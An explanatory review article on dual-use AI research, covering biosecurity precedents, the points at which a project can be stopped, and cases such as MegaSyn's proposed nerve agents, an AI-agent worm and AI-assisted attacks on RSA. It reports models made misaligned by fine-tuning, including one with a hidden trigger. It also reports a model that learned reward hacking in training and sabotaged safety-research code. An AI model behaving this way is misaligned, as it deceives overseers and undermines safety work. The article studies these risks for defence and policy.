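# Dual-use AI research: how open-ended work leads to harm, and how laboratories review and restrict it

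## What dual use means in AI research, and when a project can be stopped

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from arms control, and biologists later built much of their oversight of dangerous experiments around it. An example in artificial intelligence (AI) is a language model that can draft both ordinary business letters and fraudulent ones. AI companies, universities, funders and conferences all have to decide whether to begin such work, how much to publish, and who may have the code or the finished model. Each decision depends on how likely the harm is and how early anyone can foresee it.

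### Two senses of the term

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's 2021 export regulation likewise covers goods, software and technology that can serve both purposes, including anything that helps to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Officials apply the regulation through a list of items. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, the philosopher Hähnel (2024) objects that no such list is ever complete (the EU's did not include AI technologies when he wrote) and that a list does not rank its items by ethical importance.

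In the broader sense, which doesn't refer to the military, knowledge or a tool is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whoever pursues them. AI researchers mostly use the term this way. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), for instance, applies it to simulations in which language models play the members of a society. A government can use such a simulation to test a policy, and someone else can use it to perfect a manipulation campaign. The broad sense suits AI better because harms such as fraud and stalking don't require a military, but it has an obvious defect.

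The mere possibility of misuse is too broad a test for dual use, because kitchen knives, spreadsheets, search engines and most of statistics would all meet it. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) point out that a murderer can use a kitchen knife and a bomber can load a car with explosives. They blame the term "dual use" for much of the confusion in their field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, add that it would be very strange to hold a knife's manufacturer responsible for a stabbing.

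A protein-structure predictor is a harder case. These programs, the best known of which is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, compute a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Biologists use them to study diseases and look for drugs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that the techniques behind the design of medicines and proteins can also support harmful applications, and that suppressing them broadly could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. The worst outcome would be far more harmful than a stabbing, but anyone who wanted to turn a predicted shape into a weapon would still have to choose a target, make the substance and get it to work.

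A police force or a company can put a better face-matching algorithm into its cameras with little further research, and patents offer one way to see how often computer-vision work ends up in surveillance technology. For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Surveillance by governments and companies was among the harms respondents named most often, and one respondent checked for it by asking, "How could a corporation or government use this to surveil people?"

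### Severity, directness and uplift

Three further questions distinguish these examples. One is how severe the harm could be, including how many people it could reach. Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose reserving "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use, which would exclude the knife.

Directness depends on how many further steps someone has to take between the result and the harm. Hähnel contrasts nuclear material, which is dangerous in itself, with a scientific publication, which becomes dangerous only under other conditions, such as a careless review before it appears and a malevolent reader afterwards. When the danger comes from the content of a publication, it is usually called an information hazard, which means a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and a method can't be recalled once thousands of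 people have read it.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a result or model than with what was already available. A paper that repeats a textbook gives none, however alarming its subject. Uplift also depends on the attacker, because a model that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge may still help a beginner past several obstacles. In biology, one of the main obstacles has been tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people rarely acquire outside professional laboratories. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts it among the primary historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and AI companies now test whether their models weaken it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help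 to novices in developing biological weapons, a weaker finding than measured uplift.

On these questions, the protein predictor scores high for severity and low for directness, while the face-recognition method scores low for severity and high for directness. The uplift from either depends on how much it improves on what people could already get. The three questions do not set a threshold for concern. Imperiale and Casadevall, writing about biology after a decade of attempts to set one, observed that scientists had a reasonably precise definition of worrying research but still could not agree on what it covered, because applying it required judging risks and benefits that nobody could quantify with confidence.

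### Misuse, accident and harm from the intended use

Misuse is the deliberate use of a result or tool to cause harm. It differs from accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory or an AI system malfunctioning, and from harm that a product causes while working as designed. Kaffee and colleagues define dual use narrowly as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. They exclude translation software that reproduces gender stereotypes, because nobody intends that harm, and programs that predict whether an offender will reoffend, because they consider the primary use of those programs already harmful. Bengio and colleagues similarly divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on employment.

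The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Leaving details out of a paper may hinder an attacker but does nothing about a leak. Checking users' identities may keep out a fraudster, but it doesn't stop a police force from using a face-recognition product that a company built for it.

The distinction is also unclear for face recognition. People disagree about whether mass surveillance is a misuse of the method or its main use, and the original researchers may not have had surveillance in mind at all. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones (2026) argues that researchers' intent accounts for only a small part of the responsibility for harm, because harm arises as research circulates and other people repurpose it. Intent still helps to sort cases afterward, but it is a poor guide to which projects need watching, since very few researchers set out to do harm.

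### Why the applications of curiosity-driven work are hard to see

Curiosity-driven research is chosen to answer a question, with no fixed application in mind. The label describes a motive, and researchers can change how they describe their motives. When a team published its reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, it wrote that "historical curiosity" had driven the work. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the team added a statement late in revision that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health.

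Hähnel holds that nobody can predict which theoretical knowledge someone will use, for what purpose and when. This applies to general AI methods, such as his example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify military targets and, once adapted, cancer cells. A researcher who improves the algorithm in general improves it for both uses, and could not list all the others. The benefits are just as hard to predict, since Imperiale and Casadevall note that basic research may have no obvious use for many years. A reviewer who has to weigh such a project at the start therefore lacks information about both its harms and its benefits.

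A practical aim makes a project's results easier to predict, but they can still be unexpected. In 2001, researchers at an Australian laboratory altered a mouse virus while trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for wild mice, and were surprised to find that the new version was more virulent, even in immune animals.

### How biology arrived at "dual-use research of concern"

AI researchers borrow vocabulary from the life sciences, which have worked on this problem for longer. The starting point is the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report after the chair of its committee. Writing after the anthrax letters of 2001, the committee described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same techniques serve medicine and biological weapons, and concluded that nobody could draw a categorical line in advance between legitimate and prohibited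 research. It preferred that scientists govern themselves. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making an infectious agent more lethal, and wanted them to require approval from local biosafety committees, but it advised the government not to regulate scientific publishing. In 2007 a federal advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, defined dual-use research of concern as research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows this definition considerably. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the board's proposals then waited more than four years for an official response.

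In late 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on a bird-flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Both had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans. The board had no legal power over publication, but the government asked for its advice. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full because it judged that the benefits did not justify the security risks. It advised the journals to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the work. The journals agreed on condition that health officials and others with a need to know could still get those details. In March 2012 the board learned that no such arrangement was feasible and that redaction would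 bring the papers under export controls, so it had to choose between full publication and none. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board voted unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other. The government then issued a policy that required funders to examine proposals involving at least one of 15 agents and at least one of seven experimental effects. By Epstein's reading, this policy would have caught the bird-flu work at the proposal stage. US rules have changed several times since.

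### Where an AI project can be stopped or changed

The board reviewed the bird-flu research only after the experiments were finished and the papers written, so it had few options left. An AI project goes through similar stages, plus one that biology mostly lacks, the release of a working artefact that anyone can copy for free.

| Point | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researcher, a supervisor or the head of a laboratory | Choose a different question or narrow it |
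| Funding | A public or private funder; in a company, its managers | Refuse the money or attach conditions |
| Experiments | The research team, and an ethics board where rules require one | Change the method, drop a test, stop |
| Paper | The authors and their employer, then journal editors or conference organisers | Leave out details, delay, reject |
| Release of code or weights | The authors or their employer | Withhold, release in steps, choose the recipients |
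| Deployment | The company that runs the system, its customers, regulators | Block some uses, watch for abuse, withdraw the system |

Ethics review can take place at any of these points. People other than the project's authors examine it and may advise, set conditions or refuse approval. The oldest form is the institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, which must approve research on human subjects. An IRB protects the people in the study, and Kaffee and colleagues complain that ethical review therefore concentrates on individual subjects and neglects the wider effects on society. Much AI research also has no human subjects. When the paper is ready, some conferences ask for an impact statement, in which authors describe the possible social consequences of their work. A worried reviewer can raise an ethics flag to request an examination of the paper's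 ethics.

At release, a developer decides how widely to share a model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training. If the weights are open, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer can no longer enforce the controls listed under deployment. One intermediate option is staged release, which means publishing a model or result in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The other is gated access, also called structured, tiered or managed access, which means giving a model, code or data only to vetted users under agreed terms. The biosecurity board wanted gated access in 2012, but it was not available.

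The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for the life sciences, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* summarises, shares responsibility among scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations. A large AI company fills many of these roles itself. It pays for the work, carries it out, decides on publication and runs the product, so outsiders may not hear of a project until it is finished.

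Opinions differ on which point matters most. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, wants measures early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern. Kaffee and colleagues designed their checklist for the later stages, because harms are often easier to identify once the code or model exists. They had also found that researchers who thought about misuse did so mainly while choosing a topic and writing up, and less after submission. That result rests on 48 complete responses, mostly from Europe and North America, and more than half of the respondents said that the stages listed did not fit their practice. The two positions are compatible, since early checks take little effort but are less well informed than later ones. A developer can still change its mind until it releases the weights.

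### What kinds of evidence exist

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often AI research leads to harm and whether any of these checks help. Case reports, in which researchers describe a harmful use they found for their own work, prove that a path from research to harm exists and show how someone noticed it. They cannot be used to estimate a rate, because nobody writes up the thousands of projects in which nothing happened. Studies that trace papers through citations and patents are better evidence of frequency, at least for uses that leave public documents. However, a patent that cites a paper does not prove that anyone built the device or that the inventor needed the paper.

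Formal models show what follows from given assumptions about benefits, attackers and rival laboratories. They are useful for finding the assumption that a disagreement depends on, but they do not provide facts about the world. Surveys record what researchers believe about misuse. In prediction exercises, people name harms or uses in advance. These exercises test foresight only if someone later compares the answers with events.

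Records of ethics reviews show how often reviewers objected and what researchers changed in response, but not whether the changes prevented misuse, because misuse that never happened can't be observed. Companies' own documents are often the only source on decisions made inside their laboratories, and the companies choose what to include. Tests of release restrictions come closest to an experiment. Researchers withhold data from a model or limit access to it, then measure what a would-be attacker can still do. The results apply to the attackers, tools and time limits in the test, and a determined person outside it may have more help, tools and time.

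## Case reports: researchers who found a harmful use of their own work

Researchers who find a harmful use of their own work sometimes publish an account of it. Four such accounts, from 2022 to 2026, concern drug design, language-model training, malicious software and cryptography. An outsider's question prompted the drug-design experiment, and the language-model result was accidental. The teams that worked on malicious software and cryptography set out to find attacks.

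### A drug-design program that proposed nerve agents

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the Spiez Laboratory invited the company in 2020 to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI tools for drug discovery. The laboratory is a Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the talk was for a conference it runs every two years on new science that could affect the weapons treaties.

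Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, already had a program, MegaSyn, that proposes new molecules and scores each one with models that predict its effects in the body. Ordinarily, predicted toxicity lowers a molecule's score. Ekins and Urbina wanted to know what MegaSyn would propose if predicted toxicity raised the score instead.

In less than six hours on ordinary hardware, MegaSyn produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a dose of 6 to 10 milligrams, and other known chemical weapons, although the program's training data contained none of these agents. Many of the others were new, and the scoring model predicted that some of these would be more toxic than VX.

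The company had worked on Ebola and on neurotoxins, but Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that "the thought" of misuse "had never previously struck us". The company had also used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same protein as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Urbina told Scientific American that the toxic run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". It needed no skills or software beyond those used in the drug search, so a reviewer who looked only at the company's tools would have had no reason to single it out.

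The predictions made both men uncomfortable. They did not use the computer to narrow the list, and they did not make or test any of the substances. They decided to publish, and the Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the manuscript before the team submitted it to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The team had left out details of the method, which only the reviewers could see, and Ekins says the editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months, and the journal accidentally released the article before telling the team.

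Urbina and Ekins wrote the article, a short commentary, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi. It appeared in 2022 and brought them a lot of official attention. They briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March, and in June Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The FBI phoned them, and companies also got in touch, some with business ideas.

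Critics have objected that the toxicity was only a prediction. MegaSyn's rediscovery of VX is some evidence that the search was finding the right kinds of molecules, but it doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar ones would actually be toxic. Only laboratory tests could determine that, and the team had good reasons not to run them.

Other critics doubt a list of molecules brings anyone much closer to making a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. As with the protein predictor, most of the difficult steps would remain. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody had shown that the software helped with weapons development. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University,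 partly disagreed, because she thought the ease of generating so many candidates could still speed up the work.

The commentary had anticipated some of this. It acknowledged that nobody had made the molecules but argued that making them might not be very hard, because hundreds of companies synthesise chemicals to order and few checks stop them from making a new, extremely toxic one. Urbina and Ekins also defended the study as a first step in drawing attention to the problem, a more modest claim than having found new weapons.

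MegaSyn provided no uplift for the known agents, since chemists had described VX decades earlier. The new molecules could matter more, because a substance that nobody has described can't be on a control list. But they were not synthesized or tested, so the size of that uplift is unknown. Withholding the method had limited value, because anyone can download similar open-source software.

The team instead proposed controlling access. Developers could put users on a waiting list and check their credentials, or offer a program only through an online interface that limits how many molecules a user can generate. In later slides, Ekins was less sure about the episode. Publishing had led to more engagement with dual use, he wrote, "but should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing benefits and risks before such work begins, but worries that people could use restrictions on AI as part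 of a broader attack on science.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, training it further on a small set of examples, because this is an inexpensive way to teach it one task. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying whether fine-tuned models could describe what they had learned. One of their models had learned to write code with security holes. When the researchers asked it to rate its alignment with human values, it gave a low score, which they had not expected from a model fine-tuned only on insecure code.

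Betley and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. "Misaligned" here covers answers that are hostile to people or plainly harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or making dangerous suggestions to a user who says they are bored. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

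The researchers then looked for the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a computer-security class. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger, and it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have passed this model as safe.

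The researchers published the paper in February 2025 and released their data and code, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. The argument for openness was that developers could cause the problem without meaning to. Companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, and some of those tasks have unpleasant associations, as when a security team trains a model to imitate an attacker. A company can't test for a side effect it has never heard of. The researchers also raised the possibility that someone might slip such examples into training data on purpose, but left that for later work.

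Withholding the finding on emergent misalignment would have done little to hinder attackers. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can already train it directly on harmful answers, which is simpler and more reliable than training it on insecure code and hoping that it becomes misaligned more broadly. The version with a hidden trigger is more worrying, although researchers had planted triggers in language models before. Emergent misalignment is mainly an accident risk and secondarily a misuse risk.

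Research on emergent misalignment quickly helped defenders. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified patterns inside the affected models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough for a university group with little money to study.

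The most practical result came from Anthropic in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training. As it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in other ways, and in some tests it sabotaged code meant for safety research. The researchers largely prevented this broader misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Developers would have had much less reason to look for this side effect, or to try this odd remedy, if Betley's team had kept its result private.

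The significance of the original finding is still debatable. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were unobjectionable, even on questions chosen to show the effect, and the open-weight models that the team tried gave objectionable answers less often. Another language model graded the answers. Some of the worst answers read like lines for a film villain, so a sceptic could argue that the model had picked up a role rather than a stable set of aims. That objection affects the interpretation of the finding more than the risk, since dangerous advice is just as dangerous to a user when the model is playing a role.

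### A computer worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself between machines. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. Such worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so an organisation can stop one by repairing the flaws it exploits. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a worm could overcome that limit by using a language model to work out a new attack for each machine it reached.

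Other researchers had shown that AI agents could break into computers and that a malicious prompt could copy itself between AI email assistants. Nobody had combined an agent's planning with a worm's self-replication, and tests had suggested that models small enough to run on a single graphics processor were not capable enough. Model size matters because a worm that relied on a commercial model would stop working as soon as the company noticed and cut it off. A small open-weight model can run on the victims' own machines, at their expense and outside any company's safeguards.

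Guan and colleagues built such a worm and ran it in 15 experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines. Each run lasted seven days without human direction. On average, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62% of the network. It also read published warnings about three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended, and used them to exploit those flaws. This ability is a danger to organisations that take weeks to install updates. A repair for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months before either worm struck.

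The team did not improve the worm's ability to hide, since that would have helped an attacker without strengthening the evidence. It told university officials about the work so they could help protect the equipment, and informed several Canadian government bodies before release. It then removed from the manuscript parts of the worm's design, the tools it used and some details of the results.

The team has kept the worm's code, settings and experimental data, and the university is setting up a procedure for vetted researchers to apply to use them for defensive work. Microsoft researchers also used this kind of gated access for part of their study of AI-designed proteins and the software that screens DNA orders. Guan and colleagues plan to release the test network openly, along with an account of their containment measures. Other groups will then be able to test defences without having the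 worm.

The team withheld the code but published its main discovery, that a small, free model is good enough. This is perhaps the most useful thing an attacker could learn from the paper, and it appears in the abstract. A skilled group that knows this can try to build its own version. The redactions probably slow such a group down somewhat and put the project out of reach of less skilled people, but nobody has measured either effect. The team wrote that it wanted the evidence to be credible enough for scientific scrutiny while limiting what would materially help an attacker.

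That scrutiny is harder for the same reason. When the team released the paper, it was still under peer review and there was not yet a procedure for vetted access, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment. Unlike the US biosecurity board with the bird-flu papers, the worm team at least controls the material and can take the time to set up a procedure.

The experiment shows that the combination works under favourable conditions, but the percentages don't establish what share of an actual company's machines a worm would capture. The researchers had placed a common, real-world weakness on each of the 33 machines. A company's network may have fewer such weaknesses, or staff who notice an intruder that makes no effort to hide. However, a criminal would add the concealment that the researchers left out.

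A more basic objection is Ekins's question of whether anyone should do such work at all. The drug designers listed molecules but stopped before making any of them. The worm team had to build a working worm, because a theoretical description would not have settled whether the threat was real. Guan and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, arguing that governments and defenders need evidence before they will prepare. They proposed defences including ways to detect AI-driven worms, stricter isolation between parts of a network, and a version of their system that finds and repairs flaws. Whether their judgement was right depends largely on how soon someone else would have built the same thing, which cannot be determined from case reports.

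### Weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA

RSA is a widely used method for encrypting messages and for signing them so that recipients can check who sent them. Its security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. A key's length is the size of that number in bits. NIST, the US standards agency, has long barred 1,024-bit keys for new signatures, though it still allows them for checking old ones. Most current systems use 2,048 bits or more.

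In September 2026, researchers forged signatures under a 1,024-bit key without working out the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described the attack as practical against keys of that length and reported that it also lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. The experiment took five months. Cryptographers at Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria then asked how much cheaper AI agents could make it.

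DeepMind posted the results online in November as two technical papers, one on forging signatures and one on factoring keys. Antipov (2026) gives a careful account of both in Russian in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Two agents repeated the September attack on the same key in less than four days. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments across many computers, and fixed their own errors without human debugging. Forging one signature took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, down from 1,380. Most of this 3.5-fold saving came from better code and better organisation of the calculations rather than a new idea about RSA.

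The papers also contain two larger estimates that nobody has tested at full scale. For one common type of signature, DeepMind estimated that a new method would improve on the earlier one by a factor of about 1,600. The paper on factoring proposes a way to attack many keys together. After a preparatory calculation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key would take about one-thirtieth as much. This saving comes from a mathematical model, and no one has yet written the software.

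The decision to publish was easier here than for the worm. DeepMind studied a key length that the standards agency had already told people to abandon, and the papers report no attacks on working systems. The forgery requires enormous computing power (DeepMind used up to 300,000 processor cores) and a signing service that accepts about 4 billion requests. The risk falls mainly on people who still run old equipment, and a public result gives them a reason to replace it. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

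Security researchers usually tell the people responsible for a flawed system before they tell the public. Anthropic did this after its models helped find an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Anthropic gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and informed NIST's public mailing list when it released its results. It also sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. Anthropic could warn HAWK's designers privately because they were a small group, but a private warning could not have reached everyone with old RSA keys, which are scattered across devices whose owners may not know they have them.

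Most of the debate about the DeepMind work concerns its significance. Antipov warns against taking the 1,600-fold estimate for a measured result, which would suggest that RSA is close to being broken. The agents did achieve a 3.5-fold saving on an obsolete key. That is a modest result in cryptography, but it is more impressive as evidence about AI, because the agents did in days an experiment that had taken specialists months.

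A few weeks later two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, made the opposite choice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, and that the companies will not publish their methods and will switch systems by mid-2027. In early December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that the companies' unpublished discoveries had prompted the warning.

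The models did not create the weaknesses, as the companies' remark that the flaws have always existed implies. But a flaw that nobody knows about is much less dangerous than one with published instructions, so this is an information hazard in the strict sense. Secrecy makes sense while people still depend on the affected systems and need time to replace them, but it leaves everyone else guessing how urgent the replacement is. Mowshowitz describes a period of rumours, some apparently based on a misreading of a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, followed by complaints that the coverage was overblown. As far as Mowshowitz knows, nobody has "cracked" encryption.

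*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers set up a Cryptography Incident Review Group in late November to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. Such a panel could tell the public how serious a secret finding is without revealing the method, if companies show it their work.

### Who writes such reports

None of the four accounts includes a victim, or any sign that someone outside the project used the result for harm. The drug designers and Betley's team were surprised by results in their own specialities, so experts in a method don't always foresee how it can be used.

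How much the researchers withheld roughly tracked how much publication was likely to help attackers. Betley's team released its data, which developers needed more than attackers did, and DeepMind published openly on a key length that was already obsolete. The drug designers left out details of their method, and the worm team did not release its working worm. Four cases are too few to establish a norm. They were also almost certain to make the researchers look responsible, because researchers who expect criticism of their conduct have little reason to describe it in a journal.

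Publicity also affects the selection. A list containing VX is more newsworthy than a slightly improved method for tracking people through a crowd, though the second may do more harm over time. A team that doesn't notice a harmful use can't report it, and a person who exploits someone else's research has good reason to keep quiet. The findings at OpenAI and Anthropic are rare known examples from this otherwise unreported group, and the public learned of them only after the NSA had issued a warning. Estimating how often research leads to harm would require a set of projects chosen before anyone knew their outcomes.

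## Studies that trace AI research to its later uses

Academic conference proceedings come close to such a set, because reviewers choose the papers for their technical merit, usually years before anyone knows what companies will do with them. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) examines papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the most influential conference on software that interprets images and video. It links more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 with more than 23,000 patents that cite them, to find out how much of this work had to do with watching people. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

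### Computer-vision papers and surveillance patents

A team of six, some of them computer-vision experts, read a random sample of 100 papers from 2010 to 2020, along with one patent citing each paper. They recorded the most personal kind of data that each technology extracts.

| Most personal target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, mostly faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
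| Spaces such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal data, such as preferences or social status | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows cover papers and patents that extract data about humans. They add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, the study's best-known figures. The category is broad enough to include a paper whose program divides a picture of an office into the objects in it. The narrower category of bodies and body parts, with 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents, is closer to what most people would call surveillance technology. Every paper in the sample was cited by at least one patent, so the percentages describe the part of computer vision that inventors took up.

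The team searched the full set of patents by computer for 57 words and phrases. A patent that contained any of them counted as a surveillance patent, and a paper counted as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. By this measure, 50% of the 1990s papers cited by any patent were used in surveillance. For the 2010s the share was 79%, and the number of papers used in surveillance was more than five times as high. Most of this increase occurred because patents cited more papers overall, 664 of those from the 1990s and 2,327 of those from the 2010s. If the surveillance share had stayed at 50%, the number used in surveillance would still have been three and a half times as high.

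The word list is the weakest part of the design. It includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "office", "street", "man" and "hand", and a simple search for "hand" would match "on the other hand". The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, a small sample for a common word, and dropped ambiguous ones such as "store", which often referred to data storage. The search probably counted some harmless patents, but it probably also missed some surveillance patents, because it flagged only about half of the 23,000, compared with 86% of the sample that people read.

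Even a perfect count of surveillance patents would not measure harm. Many patented inventions never become products, and inventors and patent examiners may cite a paper only to show what already existed. Some of the technology also protects people. The list includes "pedestrian", for example, and a car has to detect a pedestrian before it can brake for one.

Kalluri and colleagues have answers to some of this. They recorded uses that the researchers and inventors themselves described, so their findings do not depend on unforeseen misuse by "bad actors". Drawing on earlier scholarship about surveillance, they also argue that the mere possibility of monitoring makes people afraid and leads them to censor themselves. They consider their counts a lower bound, partly because for a small number of patents they could search only the abstract, and partly because researchers often leave out or obscure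 uses on people, for example by calling them "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the labels in its first figure, in tiny type, include "person" and "person sitting". In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, a member of the team, says this habit makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences.

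The point about self-described uses is persuasive for the papers that the team read, because many of those researchers named applications to people and so could foresee them. It is less persuasive for the fivefold increase, since a word in a later patent is poor evidence of what the researchers had in mind. A patent that nobody uses can't cause much fear or self-censorship. The counts are a lower bound only if the missed patents outnumber the false matches, and the checks were too small to establish that.

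Abeba Birhane, who led the research with Kalluri, told LatestLY's *5-Fold Surge in Research Linked to Surveillance-Enabling Patents* that more than a small portion of computer vision is harmful, contrary to the usual view. In 69% of the field's subfields, most of the papers that patents cited had led to at least one surveillance patent. These subfields included innocuous-sounding topics such as background subtraction, which separates moving things from a still scene. A reviewer who looked only for face recognition would therefore miss much of the research that leads to surveillance. But a measure that flags most of a field doesn't help reviewers pick out the projects that need watching.

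### From face synthesis to sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a synthetic image or video that appears to show a real person. It is easier to trace research to harm with deepfakes than with the patents, because people who make sexual deepfakes use the published software and models directly.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) describes early face-swapping methods, which located landmarks on a face and warped it to fit another picture. Later methods learn a representation of the face and adapt it to the lighting in a video. In 2018, developers released DeepFaceLab, a free program for swapping faces. They wrote in *DeepFaceLab* (2020) that they wanted to entertain people, make them more aware of manipulated video, and supply examples to researchers who work on detecting forgeries. The software also became a standard tool for pornographic deepfakes. It took considerable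 skill to use, so a small number of people made most of the images, and they mainly targeted female celebrities.

Two other lines of research removed the need for skill. One produced diffusion models, which learn to generate a picture by reversing a process that adds noise to it. Stable Diffusion, a family of such models with open weights, appeared in 2022. The other produced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. It trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Researchers introduced it for language models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that someone with as few as 20 photographs of a person could use these techniques to make a model of that person in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

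Deepfake pornography was already circulating when DeepFaceLab came out, so a reviewer would have had strong reason to expect sexual misuse of the software. LoRA probably did more to spread the practice because it made the technique accessible to beginners, but a reviewer of LoRA would have had almost no reason to expect such misuse.

Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined more closely, 96% depicted women. They relied on names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons never ran the models, so they can't say how many downloads led to sexual images or how many images each user made. They also had no access to privately shared models.

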